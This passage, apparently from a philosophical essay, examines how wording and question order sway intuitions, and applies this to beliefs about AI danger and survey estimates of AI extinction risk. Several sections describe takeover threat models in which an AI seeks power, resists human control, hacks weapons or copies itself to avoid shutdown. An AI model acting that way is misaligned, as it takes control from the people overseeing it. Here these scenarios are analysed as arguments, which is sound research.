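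Trolley cases provide better evidence. In the sidetrack dilemma, someone can turn a runaway train away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save the five only by pushing a person off a bridge into the train's path. Several research teams have given both dilemmas to people without philosophical training in different orders. Each team found that participants were more likely to call turning the train wrong if they had read the footbridge dilemma first.

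The order effect runs mostly in one direction. Reading the sidetrack dilemma first has little or no effect on what people think about pushing someone off a bridge. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed that people can concentrate on the five who will live in the sidetrack dilemma, because the one death is a separate consequence of turning the train. On the footbridge, the death is the means of saving the five, so nobody can overlook it. On their account, people who read the footbridge dilemma first then also notice the death on the sidetrack.

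Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a dilemma in which a person can push three people out of the train's path, but the same push causes someone else's death. They therefore predicted that people would already be paying attention to the victim. As they expected, reading the footbridge dilemma first made no detectable difference.

Knobe concludes that this order effect is real but narrow, which weakens any argument that generalizes from trolley cases to other moral intuitions. But researchers needed years of experiments to find out which dilemmas were vulnerable, and those dilemmas look much like the others. A philosopher who relies on an untested case therefore can't know whether it is vulnerable.

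When order and wording affect judgments about moral dilemmas, the effect can be fairly large. The significant results that Demaree-Cotton collected average 20 points, but that figure probably overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the experiments in which order and wording made little difference.

### Disgust, distraction and reflection

Other experimenters kept the question the same but tried to change people's state of mind. To test the proposal that disgust makes moral judgments harsher, psychologists exposed participants to foul smells, filthy desks and revolting films. The early effects were very large. In one study, people who had drunk something disgustingly bitter judged wrongdoing more harshly than people who had drunk something sweet, with a *d* of 1.22. This statistic is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers,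 and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

That study had 57 participants in three groups. When other researchers repeated it with 1,137, they found a negligible effect in the opposite direction. In another study, people who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film scene judged differently from people who did not. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), but a replication found a difference of only 0.01.

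Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants. The average effect was 0.11, but the studies showed strong signs of publication bias, meaning that those that found an effect were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, Landy and Goodwin estimated the effect at −0.01, or practically zero.

Attempts to make people think more or less carefully have had similarly small effects on their verdicts. Joshua Greene and colleagues asked participants to judge moral dilemmas while watching a stream of numbers and pressing a button whenever a 5 appeared. The distraction slowed judgments in favor of sacrificing one person for the greater good but did not make those judgments less common. Another team reported that people were more willing to make such sacrifices after solving puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. A replication with 729 participants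 found no significant effect.

These failures count against the idea that a bad smell or a passing mood can easily overturn a person's moral views. They do not rule out small effects, or larger ones in untested situations. Knobe had expected most of the original effects to be real, and admits that he cannot explain why people's intuitions did not shift.

### Changes in wording

Florian Cova and a large team repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy and confirmed roughly three quarters of the findings. A similar project in psychology did worse, confirming fewer than half of 100 studies. Horvath concludes from experimental philosophy's record that philosophers cannot answer the restrictionists simply by doubting the experiments.

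But many of the successful studies were not about irrelevant factors. Knobe reports a success rate of 90% for studies in which the experimenters changed the words of the story or question. His most famous experiment was of this type. The chairman of a company approves a new programme because it will make money, and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. In the version where the programme harms the environment, 82% of people said the chairman harmed it intentionally. In the version where it helps, 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

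This result is surprising, but the difference between harm and help may well be relevant to whether someone acted intentionally. A successful replication therefore confirms something about how people think of intentional action without confirming that irrelevant factors sway them. The overall replication rate is little help to restrictionists, because their argument depends on the particular studies in which the factor really was irrelevant.

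Some changes of wording do produce answers that cannot all be true. Shaun Nichols and Knobe told participants about a universe in which everything that happens is completely caused by earlier events. They asked one group whether a person there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and most said no. They asked another group whether Bill, a man in that universe who kills his wife and children, is fully morally responsible, and most said yes. If nobody there can be fully responsible, Bill is not, so at least one majority was wrong.

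Knobe classifies this as inconsistency rather than instability, because the two groups answered different questions and each answer might be stable. He puts framing effects in the same category. His case for stability therefore covers differences between groups of people and changes in outside circumstances, but not changes in a question's wording. He also cites evidence that framing effects appear in many cultures, so people around the world tend to contradict themselves in the same way.

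Knobe points out that philosophers were resolving inconsistencies long before anyone ran surveys, by comparing the conflicting judgments and giving up the less plausible one. But people can do this only if they have noticed the conflict. Someone who has met only the abstract question, or only the story about Bill, has a single clear intuition and no reason to doubt it. For that person, the restrictionist worry is as serious as it would be if the judgment varied with a smell in the room.

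### The dispute between Knobe and Stich and Machery

Knobe first made his case for similarity between groups in a shorter paper, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*. He cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants and called the results, taken together, "downright shocking". Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that did report differences, with more than 40 million participants in total. Knobe had cited only four of the papers on their list. Ten of the studies concerned the effect Knobe had discovered with his story about the chairman, and he had mentioned none of them.

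Stich and Machery also objected that all the failed replications Knobe had cited concerned studies from just two papers, the 2001 paper on knowledge and a later one on gender. Those papers openly challenged philosophers' methods, so they attracted critics who wanted to check them. Stich and Machery added that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe cited as evidence of similarity.

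A failed replication can also be wrong. Stich and Machery mention a finding about love and names that Cova's team failed to reproduce. Machery and others later showed that the team had tested too few people to detect it.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replied that the studies Stich and Machery list also show surprising similarity between demographic groups. Two groups can differ by a statistically significant amount and still give much the same pattern of answers.

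Stich and Machery disagree with Knobe partly about what counts as a demographic difference. They include personality and cognitive style, because a restrictionist could use either to challenge an intuition. Knobe treats these separately and agrees that intuitions vary with them. Both sides can therefore cite the 2017 study of Gettier cases, which had 2,230 participants. Knobe cites it as evidence that cultures agree, while Stich and Machery cite it because answers varied with personality, age and reflectiveness.

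Counting the studies on each side does not show how much intuitions vary. Stich and Machery acknowledge that some of the effects in their list are rather small, and they give no effect sizes because the original researchers did not always calculate them. Nearly all of their 40 million participants come from a single online experiment about which lives a self-driving car should spare. In a sample that large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. With a million people in each of two groups, a gap of a fifth of a percentage point would reach significance.

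Knobe's approach has the opposite weakness, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. His strongest evidence therefore comes from large studies and pooled data that show how similar the answers were, such as those on free will and names. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that people from different cultures have radically different intuitions about these standard cases, but it does not show that every philosophical intuition is similar across cultures.

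Moral judgments seem to differ more. Many of the studies on Stich and Machery's list concern them, including a 3,000-participant comparison of Chinese and Western responses to trolley dilemmas. *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* argues that "intuition" covers many different mental processes, which may be subject to different influences. If so, agreement across cultures about free will is little evidence that people agree about ethics. Stich and Machery add that professional philosophers' intuitions are often unusual, which is relevant to whether their training makes them better judges.

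In a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, people from Western cultures described themselves as more independent and people from other cultures described themselves as more closely bound to others, yet they responded alike to a thought experiment about the self. Knobe's tentative explanation for the similarities he found is that a culture may shape judgments mainly on subjects its members openly discuss. Families everywhere talk about what relatives owe one another, but hardly anyone discusses whether Bob knows what car Jill drives. People do discuss the danger of AI, in films, news reports and political debates, so if this explanation is right, their intuitions about it may differ between cultures much more than their intuitions about what Bob knows.

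## Whether the belief that AI is dangerous is an intuition at all

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged imagined cases, such as whether Bob knows what car Jill drives. The belief that AI is dangerous is a prediction, so people can look for evidence about it before the outcome is known. This difference might seem to exempt the belief from the restrictionist challenge.

### A prediction with evidence of its own

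In Gettier's example, everyone agrees about the coins and the job offer, and no further observation would settle whether Smith's belief counts as knowledge. People who disagree about AI danger, by contrast, disagree about what will happen. They can measure how much more capable AI systems become as developers use more computing power, test whether those systems seek power, and study how governments handled earlier dangerous technologies. Someone who relies on such evidence doesn't need to appeal to what seems obvious.

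But this evidence comes from existing systems. To apply it to the worst danger, which would come from systems that don't exist, people have to judge what an agent far more capable than any human would do if somebody built it. Philosophers judge thought experiments in a similar way, according to Timothy Williamson's account, which *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* (Hawke and Schoonen, 2020) takes as a model. On this account, people suppose that the case has happened and use their everyday imagination to work out what else would be true. If Williamson is right, they use much the same ability to judge Smith's coins and an imagined superintelligence. He also thinks this ability may be less reliable for far-fetched situations than for everyday ones.

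### The objection that philosophers argue for their verdicts

Another objection to restrictionists, from Cappelen and Deutsch, is that philosophers argue for their verdicts on famous cases. Their books, published in 2012 and 2015, support this with close readings of the original texts. Horvath points out that if those texts are typical, most experimenters have been testing unargued verdicts that philosophers do not rely on.

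Horvath considers the reply that these arguments may themselves rest on intuition. He answers that nobody has traced them carefully enough to show what they ultimately rest on. He adds that their premises are often general principles, such as the principle that accidentally true belief is not knowledge, and that experimenters have hardly studied intuitions about those. This is a fair point about the existing experiments, but it gives no reason to think that intuitions about principles are more stable than the ones already tested.

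Alternatively, people may reach a verdict by intuition and find an argument for it afterwards. Tomasz Wysocki tested whether arguments change verdicts, using a case in which someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Neither an argument that the person knows the time nor an argument against it had a significant effect. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann got the same result when they repeated the experiment. But Wysocki's argument for knowledge was poor, because it appealed only to the belief's practical usefulness. When Horvath and Wiegmann tried better arguments, people's verdicts changed.

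A similar test applies to beliefs about AI. Two people may give the same argument that AI is dangerous, but only one of them would become less confident if they found a mistake in it. That person's belief depends on the argument, while the other person's belief is an intuition that the argument happens to agree with.

### What one argument for danger leaves unargued

Cappelen has also written about AI risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument with two premises:

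1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Over the few thousand years they consider, humanity could survive in four main ways: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban its development, powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people detect and disable any that have such a reason. The authors argue that each faces serious difficulties.

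People who believe AI is dangerous have evidence that it will become extremely powerful. The accuracy of AI models has improved predictably with computing power, and systems that reach human level could help to build better ones. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could threaten humanity. A ban would be difficult because each developer gains by going ahead, while everyone shares the risk.

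Some sceptics doubt that current methods can produce human-level AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles matter less over millennia than over decades. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about what engineers will achieve over thousands of years, and no measured trend extends that far. The precedents for a ban are mixed. Nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors, but governments still allow cars, which kill over a million people a year. Readers have to judge for themselves which precedent AI resembles.

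To support the premise about destruction, the authors argue that AI systems will come into conflict with people. Companies will build AI workers to serve the companies' interests against those of competitors. AI systems will also compete with people for resources and, as in the five-step argument for danger, will have reason to seek power and resist human control. Researchers have already observed power-seeking in some systems.

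Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflict need not lead to destruction. National governments also favour some people over others and enter serious conflicts, but this alone does not show that they would destroy humanity if they became extremely powerful. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To reach their conclusion, Cappelen and colleagues would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in their paper.

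The authors also write that training AI on human ratings "doesn't seem like a scalable path" to preventing humanity's destruction. Svarc calls this "mere assertion", and suspects that they assume destruction will happen unless something prevents it. Someone with the danger intuition may overlook this assumption because it already seems true to them. Svarc suggests instead that AI systems might want to defer to humans or avoid violence, but admits that this is speculative too.

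The case against relying on human oversight rests partly on arithmetic, because every safeguard can fail and small risks add up. A 0.1% risk of destruction each year adds up to about a 95% risk over 3,000 years. But if the yearly risk halved every century, the total would be only about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety measures to fall behind at times as AI systems gain new abilities, but they do not estimate how often this would happen or how large the risk would be.

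They also show how to calculate an overall probability. AI destroys humanity only if all four routes to survival fail. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances that each route succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

> chance of destruction = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

The risk is 6.25% if each route has a 50% chance of success, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. The authors consider 90% too optimistic and think the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". But the formula does not determine which figures to use, and a modest change in what seems plausible makes a large difference to the result. Raising each chance of success from 50% to 70% cuts the risk from 6.25% to 0.81%.

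### What one argument against danger leaves unargued

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument that people will have several opportunities to prevent a disaster. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give the superintelligence access to weapons and fail to switch it off. According to the argument, people can prevent the threat because they could intervene at any of these checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one".

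Some of this has support. Blake Richards and several co-authors point out that AI depends on people for energy, computer chips and data centres. A superintelligence would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could run the economy without them.

But Pinker's advice works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and if they then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues identify these as unstated assumptions and doubt both. AI models have developed abilities that were difficult to predict, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. Even if both assumptions are true, the argument shows only that people could prevent a disaster. They might still fail, so it gives little support to the dismissal intuition.

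Swoboda and colleagues make assumptions of their own when they reject the later checkpoints. They define a superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything, and infer that it could probably hack into weapons systems, manipulate the public and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This is plausible, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, just as being the best safecracker doesn't guarantee being able to open every safe.

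Both arguments depend heavily on whether people would agree to stop building dangerous AI. The argument for danger works only if they would not, and the argument from checkpoints works only if they would. Someone who finds either answer obvious may not notice how little evidence there is for it.

### A dilemma for both sides

Anyone who is certain that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is absurd, therefore faces a dilemma. If they defend their belief with an argument, they can answer restrictionists by pointing to the evidence for its premises, but they must also answer objections such as Svarc's. If they keep the belief simply because it seems obvious, objections to particular arguments won't move them, but they are relying on the kind of judgment that restrictionists challenge.

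People can hide this problem from themselves by switching between the two positions. Suppose someone says that AI is dangerous because almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power. A critic replies that a father also has a reason to seek some power, and he is no threat to humanity. If the person answers that anyone can see that smarter agents are dangerous, they have abandoned the argument and returned to the intuition. Someone who dismisses the danger can make the same move. They might say that people would just switch the machine off, and then, after hearing why this might fail, answer that the whole idea is science fiction.

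Most arguments about AI combine evidence with at least one step that merely seems right, so people need to apply the dilemma to each step separately. For example, someone can be confident that AI is becoming more powerful but much less confident that conflict would lead to destruction. Horvath recommends that philosophers argue for almost all their verdicts, partly because debates between people who report different intuitions often end in stalemate. This is good advice for debates about AI too, since a report that something seems obvious gives an opponent much less to examine than a stated reason does.

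### Features that may make a case hard to judge

Some restrictionists think that verdicts can be unreliable even if they are not intuitions. In a 2017 book, Machery agreed with Cappelen and Deutsch that people judge philosophical cases with ordinary judgment, which may include conscious reasoning. He also accepted that ordinary judgment is generally reliable. To explain why it would fail in philosophy, he proposed that philosophers' cases tend to have features that disturb it. Hawke and Schoonen describe three:

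- Unusualness: ordinary life gives people no practice in judging such situations.
- Atypicality: the case separates properties that normally go together, so people's usual rules of thumb may fail.
- Entanglement: details that only make the story vivid affect people's verdicts.

Machery concluded that philosophers should suspend judgment about such cases unless they know that a case produces reliable judgments. Strohminger, reviewing *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, objects that Machery may be breaking his own rule, because his argument depends on judgments about particular experiments, such as whether an effect is large enough to matter.

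Machery was writing about philosophy, so applying his account to AI is an inference. In a stock scenario, a system far more capable than any human has the single goal of making paperclips. It takes control of the world's resources to make more paperclips, and people die because it has used up what they need to live.

Machery defines unusual situations as those that people rarely encounter in experience "or from description". Many people have read stories or seen films about murderous machines, so the scenario may be quite familiar by that standard. Even so, stories give people little useful practice, because the author decides what the machine does and no real event can correct the reader's expectations.

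Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, doubts that unusualness is a problem. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but we can easily judge whether an imaginary one is running. Machery replied that an elephant's colour is irrelevant to such judgments. Cappelen then imagined a room with one orange elephant and three of other colours, into which seven more orange ones walk. Colour now matters, and we can still easily tell that there are eight orange elephants. But we know how to count any kind of object, and we have no equally dependable method for working out what a mind far more capable than ours would do. Cappelen's examples therefore give us little reason to trust our judgments about AI.

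Atypicality is a more serious concern. In people, great practical intelligence usually comes with some ability to see that a goal is pointless, and with concern for at least a few others. The paperclip system has only the intelligence. Readers may assume it has the other traits too, and conclude that anything so clever would realise that paperclips don't matter. Or they may think of the nearest human example, a brilliant and ruthless tyrant, and assume the machine shares a tyrant's hatred or love of domination. Atypicality could therefore strengthen either the dismissal intuition or the danger intuition.

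Vivid details could make people more or less likely to judge a scenario dangerous. An AI that makes paperclips may seem silly because paperclips are slightly comic, while a description of people starving may make the scenario seem more threatening. Someone could check their own reaction by replacing the paperclips with digits of pi or a company's profits. Other details are relevant to the verdict, such as whether the system controls factories or can only answer questions, and people may find it hard to separate these from details that only change how they react.

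Hawke and Schoonen suggest judging an unusual case by dividing it into ordinary parts. In one of their examples, Paul phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a patient with his wife's name. The patient is another woman, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. It is easy to see that Paul learned nothing about his wife from the call, and her being in another hospital doesn't change that. People can judge the parts of the story reliably and combine those judgments, even if the whole story is unusual.

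This method helps only partly with the paperclip system. People have plenty of experience with competition for resources and with organisations that notice a danger too late, but none with trying to stop something that can always out-plan them. The parts of the scenario also affect one another. A more capable system would be better at hiding what it was doing, so people cannot judge whether anyone would notice the danger without first judging how capable the system is.

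Machery may also have chosen the wrong features. *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado* (Machery 2020) argues that even if Cappelen's criticisms applied to all three features, some features of the cases might still make judgments unreliable. That is true, but if Machery's list is wrong, an AI scenario's having the features on it is no evidence that people judge the scenario badly.

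## How the form of a question changes judgments of AI danger

Machery's list gives some reason to doubt people's judgments about AI, but only an experiment can show how easily those judgments change. Researchers can randomly assign people to groups and ask each group about the same thing in different words. The groups should be alike on average, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording.

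Most of this evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the latest round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how answers in the larger 2023 round varied with the wording. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six venues, and 2,778 took part. For several topics, it prepared more than one version of a question and randomly chose which one each participant received.

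Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of wording from other differences between surveys. Researchers at a public event at Harvard adapted one of the survey's extinction questions for their audience. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the gap. The question now included the word "unimpeded", and people chose from ranges instead of typing a number. The audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered, if at all.

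### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave half of the respondents dates, typically 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how probable this was by each date. It gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average reached 50%.

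Asking how likely something is within a given number of years and asking how many years it will take to reach a given probability are two ways of eliciting the same opinion. Someone who sees an even chance within 20 years should answer "50%" to the first question if given 20 years, and "20 years" to the second if given 50%. Yet the people who supplied years reached even odds after 17 years, and the people who supplied probabilities reached them after 34. The earlier rounds showed the same tendency.

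The square-root formula given earlier implies that one of these two estimates is off by a factor of at least 1.4. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. This compromise is sensible, but the combined figure will be accurate only if the errors happen to cancel.

A second comparison produced a much larger gap. The survey asked some respondents when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in both earlier rounds. This is odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people would presumably be able to do every occupation better too.

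Grace and colleagues call this a framing effect only on the assumption that the two questions describe the same event, and they offer several other explanations:

- AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when asking about high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for full automation.
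- Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their expectations.
- Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although the instructions said to consider only what was feasible.

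The last two explanations would make the gap less damaging, because people who understand two questions differently can answer both correctly. The effect of thinking about particular jobs is harder to classify. It could be an order effect of the kind that worries restrictionists. It could also be an improvement, if considering surgeons first helped people understand what "every task" involves. In that case the later date would be the more carefully considered one, and the headline date of 2047 would be too early.

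If the two questions concern the same event, the forecasts put it 24 and 93 years after the survey, so at least one is off by a factor of about two. People can accurately quote the same survey to support opposite views, citing 2047 if they find AI danger obvious and 2116 if they find it far-fetched. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects as a limitation of expert surveys for this reason.

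The surveys are more useful for tracking change, since people can misjudge a date badly and still notice that it is getting nearer. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. That shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between asking respondents for years and asking them for probabilities, but AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, so a change of wording cannot explain it. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

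### Four questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also varied their questions about the worst outcomes. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question. They assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

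| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
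| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The question about control drew the highest median, although it is narrower than the question about AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, alongside deliberate misuse, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The medians were the same in 2022. The gap in 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance, because with this many answers, a difference this large between the two means would occur less than 1% of the time if the wording had no effect.

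The group that read the narrower description gave the higher probability, though no individual was inconsistent, since nobody saw both questions. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy when one person shows it. A common explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine. If that happened here, an author who describes how people might lose control of AI can raise readers' estimates without giving them new evidence. Alternatively, the narrower question may have reminded people of a real danger they had overlooked, in which case the 5% estimate was too low. The comparison shows that at least one group's estimate was wrong, but it doesn't show which.

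Adding "within the next 100 years" should lower the probability or leave it unchanged. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance. These answers are coherent if respondents think the danger will come this century or not at all, as the forecast of 2047 would suggest. They make less sense if respondents accept the forecast of 2116, since much of the danger might then come after the time limit. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the limit, which would produce the same answers.

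The general question produced a less obvious inconsistency. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much as extinction and severe disempowerment. But the mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the question without that assumption. One plausible reason is that people leave less for the worst outcome when they must divide 100% among several, including good ones. Another is that some would not call every form of disempowerment extremely bad.

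These differences are real, but they are smaller than the restrictionist challenge might lead us to expect. Four different questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, and that another team's similar question produced a median of 2%. Grace and colleagues also found that adding an example about reducing bias in AI models to the description of AI safety research made a negligible difference to the priority respondents gave it. If judgments about AI danger depended entirely on wording, the answers should have varied much more.

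Answers varied far more among people who read the same question than between groups who read different wordings. For the question about AI advances in general, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, while no change of wording moved the median by more than five points. As with intuitions about the name "Gödel", disagreement among people who read the same words is stronger evidence that many of them are wrong than the differences between groups are.

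The agreement between medians also cannot show whether answering in percentages pushes people towards certain numbers, because all four questions required percentages.

### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

An experiment on the general public suggests that the format of a question may matter a great deal. The experiment grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of disasters caused by AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers, explained their estimates, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and others were experts on the dangers. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023 and also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison.

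When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each danger. Their median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million.

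Since 2% is 1 in 50, the first answer is 600,000 times the second. By the square-root formula, at least one of them is off by a factor of at least about 775. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300. A government that relied on these graduates would conclude that it faced either an emergency or a trivial problem, depending on the answer format.

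The graduates' median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second, so their median for AI was 40% of the overall figure in the first format and 50% in the second. They seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other threats, but no stable view of how large any of the threats is. This is a reason to trust such surveys more for ranking dangers than for estimating how likely each one is.

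We cannot tell what caused the drop, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Percentages may encourage people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, so that a person who means "very unlikely" writes 2%. The phrase "1 in X" may remind people of lotteries. Or the examples may have caused most of the drop. A participant who thinks extinction by AI is less likely than a newborn becoming president has to choose a number above 10 million, and a participant with no firm view may pick a number near the rare end of the list.

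To separate these explanations, researchers could give some people the same rare examples in percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with familiar examples, such as the roll of a die. The result would affect which estimate to trust. The lower one might be better informed if the examples taught people what small probabilities mean, but it deserves no more trust than the higher one if people just picked numbers close to those they had seen.

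In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who write 5% likewise mean something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities too. Grace adds that the effect is extreme and surprising, and that as far as she knows it has been observed only once. Even if other researchers confirmed it, they would still need to show that the new format produces better answers.

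Her point about whole numbers counts against the idea that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and round it up, but it is weaker if they have no number in mind. A researcher may feel only that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and 5% is a natural way to express that on a scale from 0 to 100. On a different scale, the researcher could express the same feeling as 1 in 10,000. The spread of answers doesn't settle whether respondents have a number in mind, because people with stronger worries would choose higher numbers on any scale.

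Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI should give lower numbers, since they would have come across such examples. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. This is relevant evidence, but people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide any reduction caused by the examples. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might protect AI researchers from the effect, but allow that it could apply to them "at some scale". Having a random half of the next survey's respondents answer in the other format would test this.

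Until someone does this, the 2% and the 1 in 30 million are equally poor support for either intuition. The experiment did not test whether people understood small numbers, so someone who finds extinction by AI absurd cannot cite the lower figure as what people believe once they do. Nor can the higher figure be cited as public agreement that AI is obviously dangerous, because the same public gave a much lower one when the format changed.

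### Describing AI in human terms

Critics often object to describing AI with words such as "think" and "decide", which they say make the systems seem more capable or more frightening than they are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change readers' views. They analysed the answers of the 815 US participants who passed a reading test.

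Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. The articles described either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend videos and products. The experimenters wrote two versions of each set, which were meant to have the same factual content. One version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

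Describing the technology in human terms made little or no difference to most answers. When Hou and colleagues combined the two kinds of technology, they found evidence against a meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including agreement that humans may lose control of AI. The result for the remaining measure, whether AI could match human teachers, was inconclusive. The result on loss of control was also inconclusive for language models alone, which are the systems people usually have in mind when they worry about it.

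This is evidence against a simple version of the challenge, in which any loaded word can sway people's opinions of AI. But the participants read for less than an hour, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure might have an effect that a single session does not. They also varied only the words used to describe AI, such as "think" instead of "mechanisms", and kept the question and answer format the same, whereas Karger and colleagues changed the answer format.

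A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. For the effect on society, the data were over 147,000 times more probable if the articles had changed people's views than if they had not. The evidence for safety testing was weaker, with a ratio of about 37, and some of that change could have come from the experimenters using different questions before and after the reading. Even these articles produced no clear shift in views on loss of control.

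A restrictionist cannot count this as instability without further argument, because the articles contained claims and reasons, and people who learn something relevant should change their minds. It would be a problem if an equally long set of reassuring articles moved people just as far the other way, so that they believed whichever set they had read last.

### Objections to asking for a probability

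Some AI researchers think the extinction questions are faulty however AI Impacts words them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of its questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

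The survey's respondents gave the lowest mean probability of disaster, 9%, to the question that assumed high-level machine intelligence, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated their answers. The median rose when Grace and colleagues specified something closer to a mechanism, the loss of human control. Van Erven may be right that a vague question produces poor answers, but they were not obviously too high.

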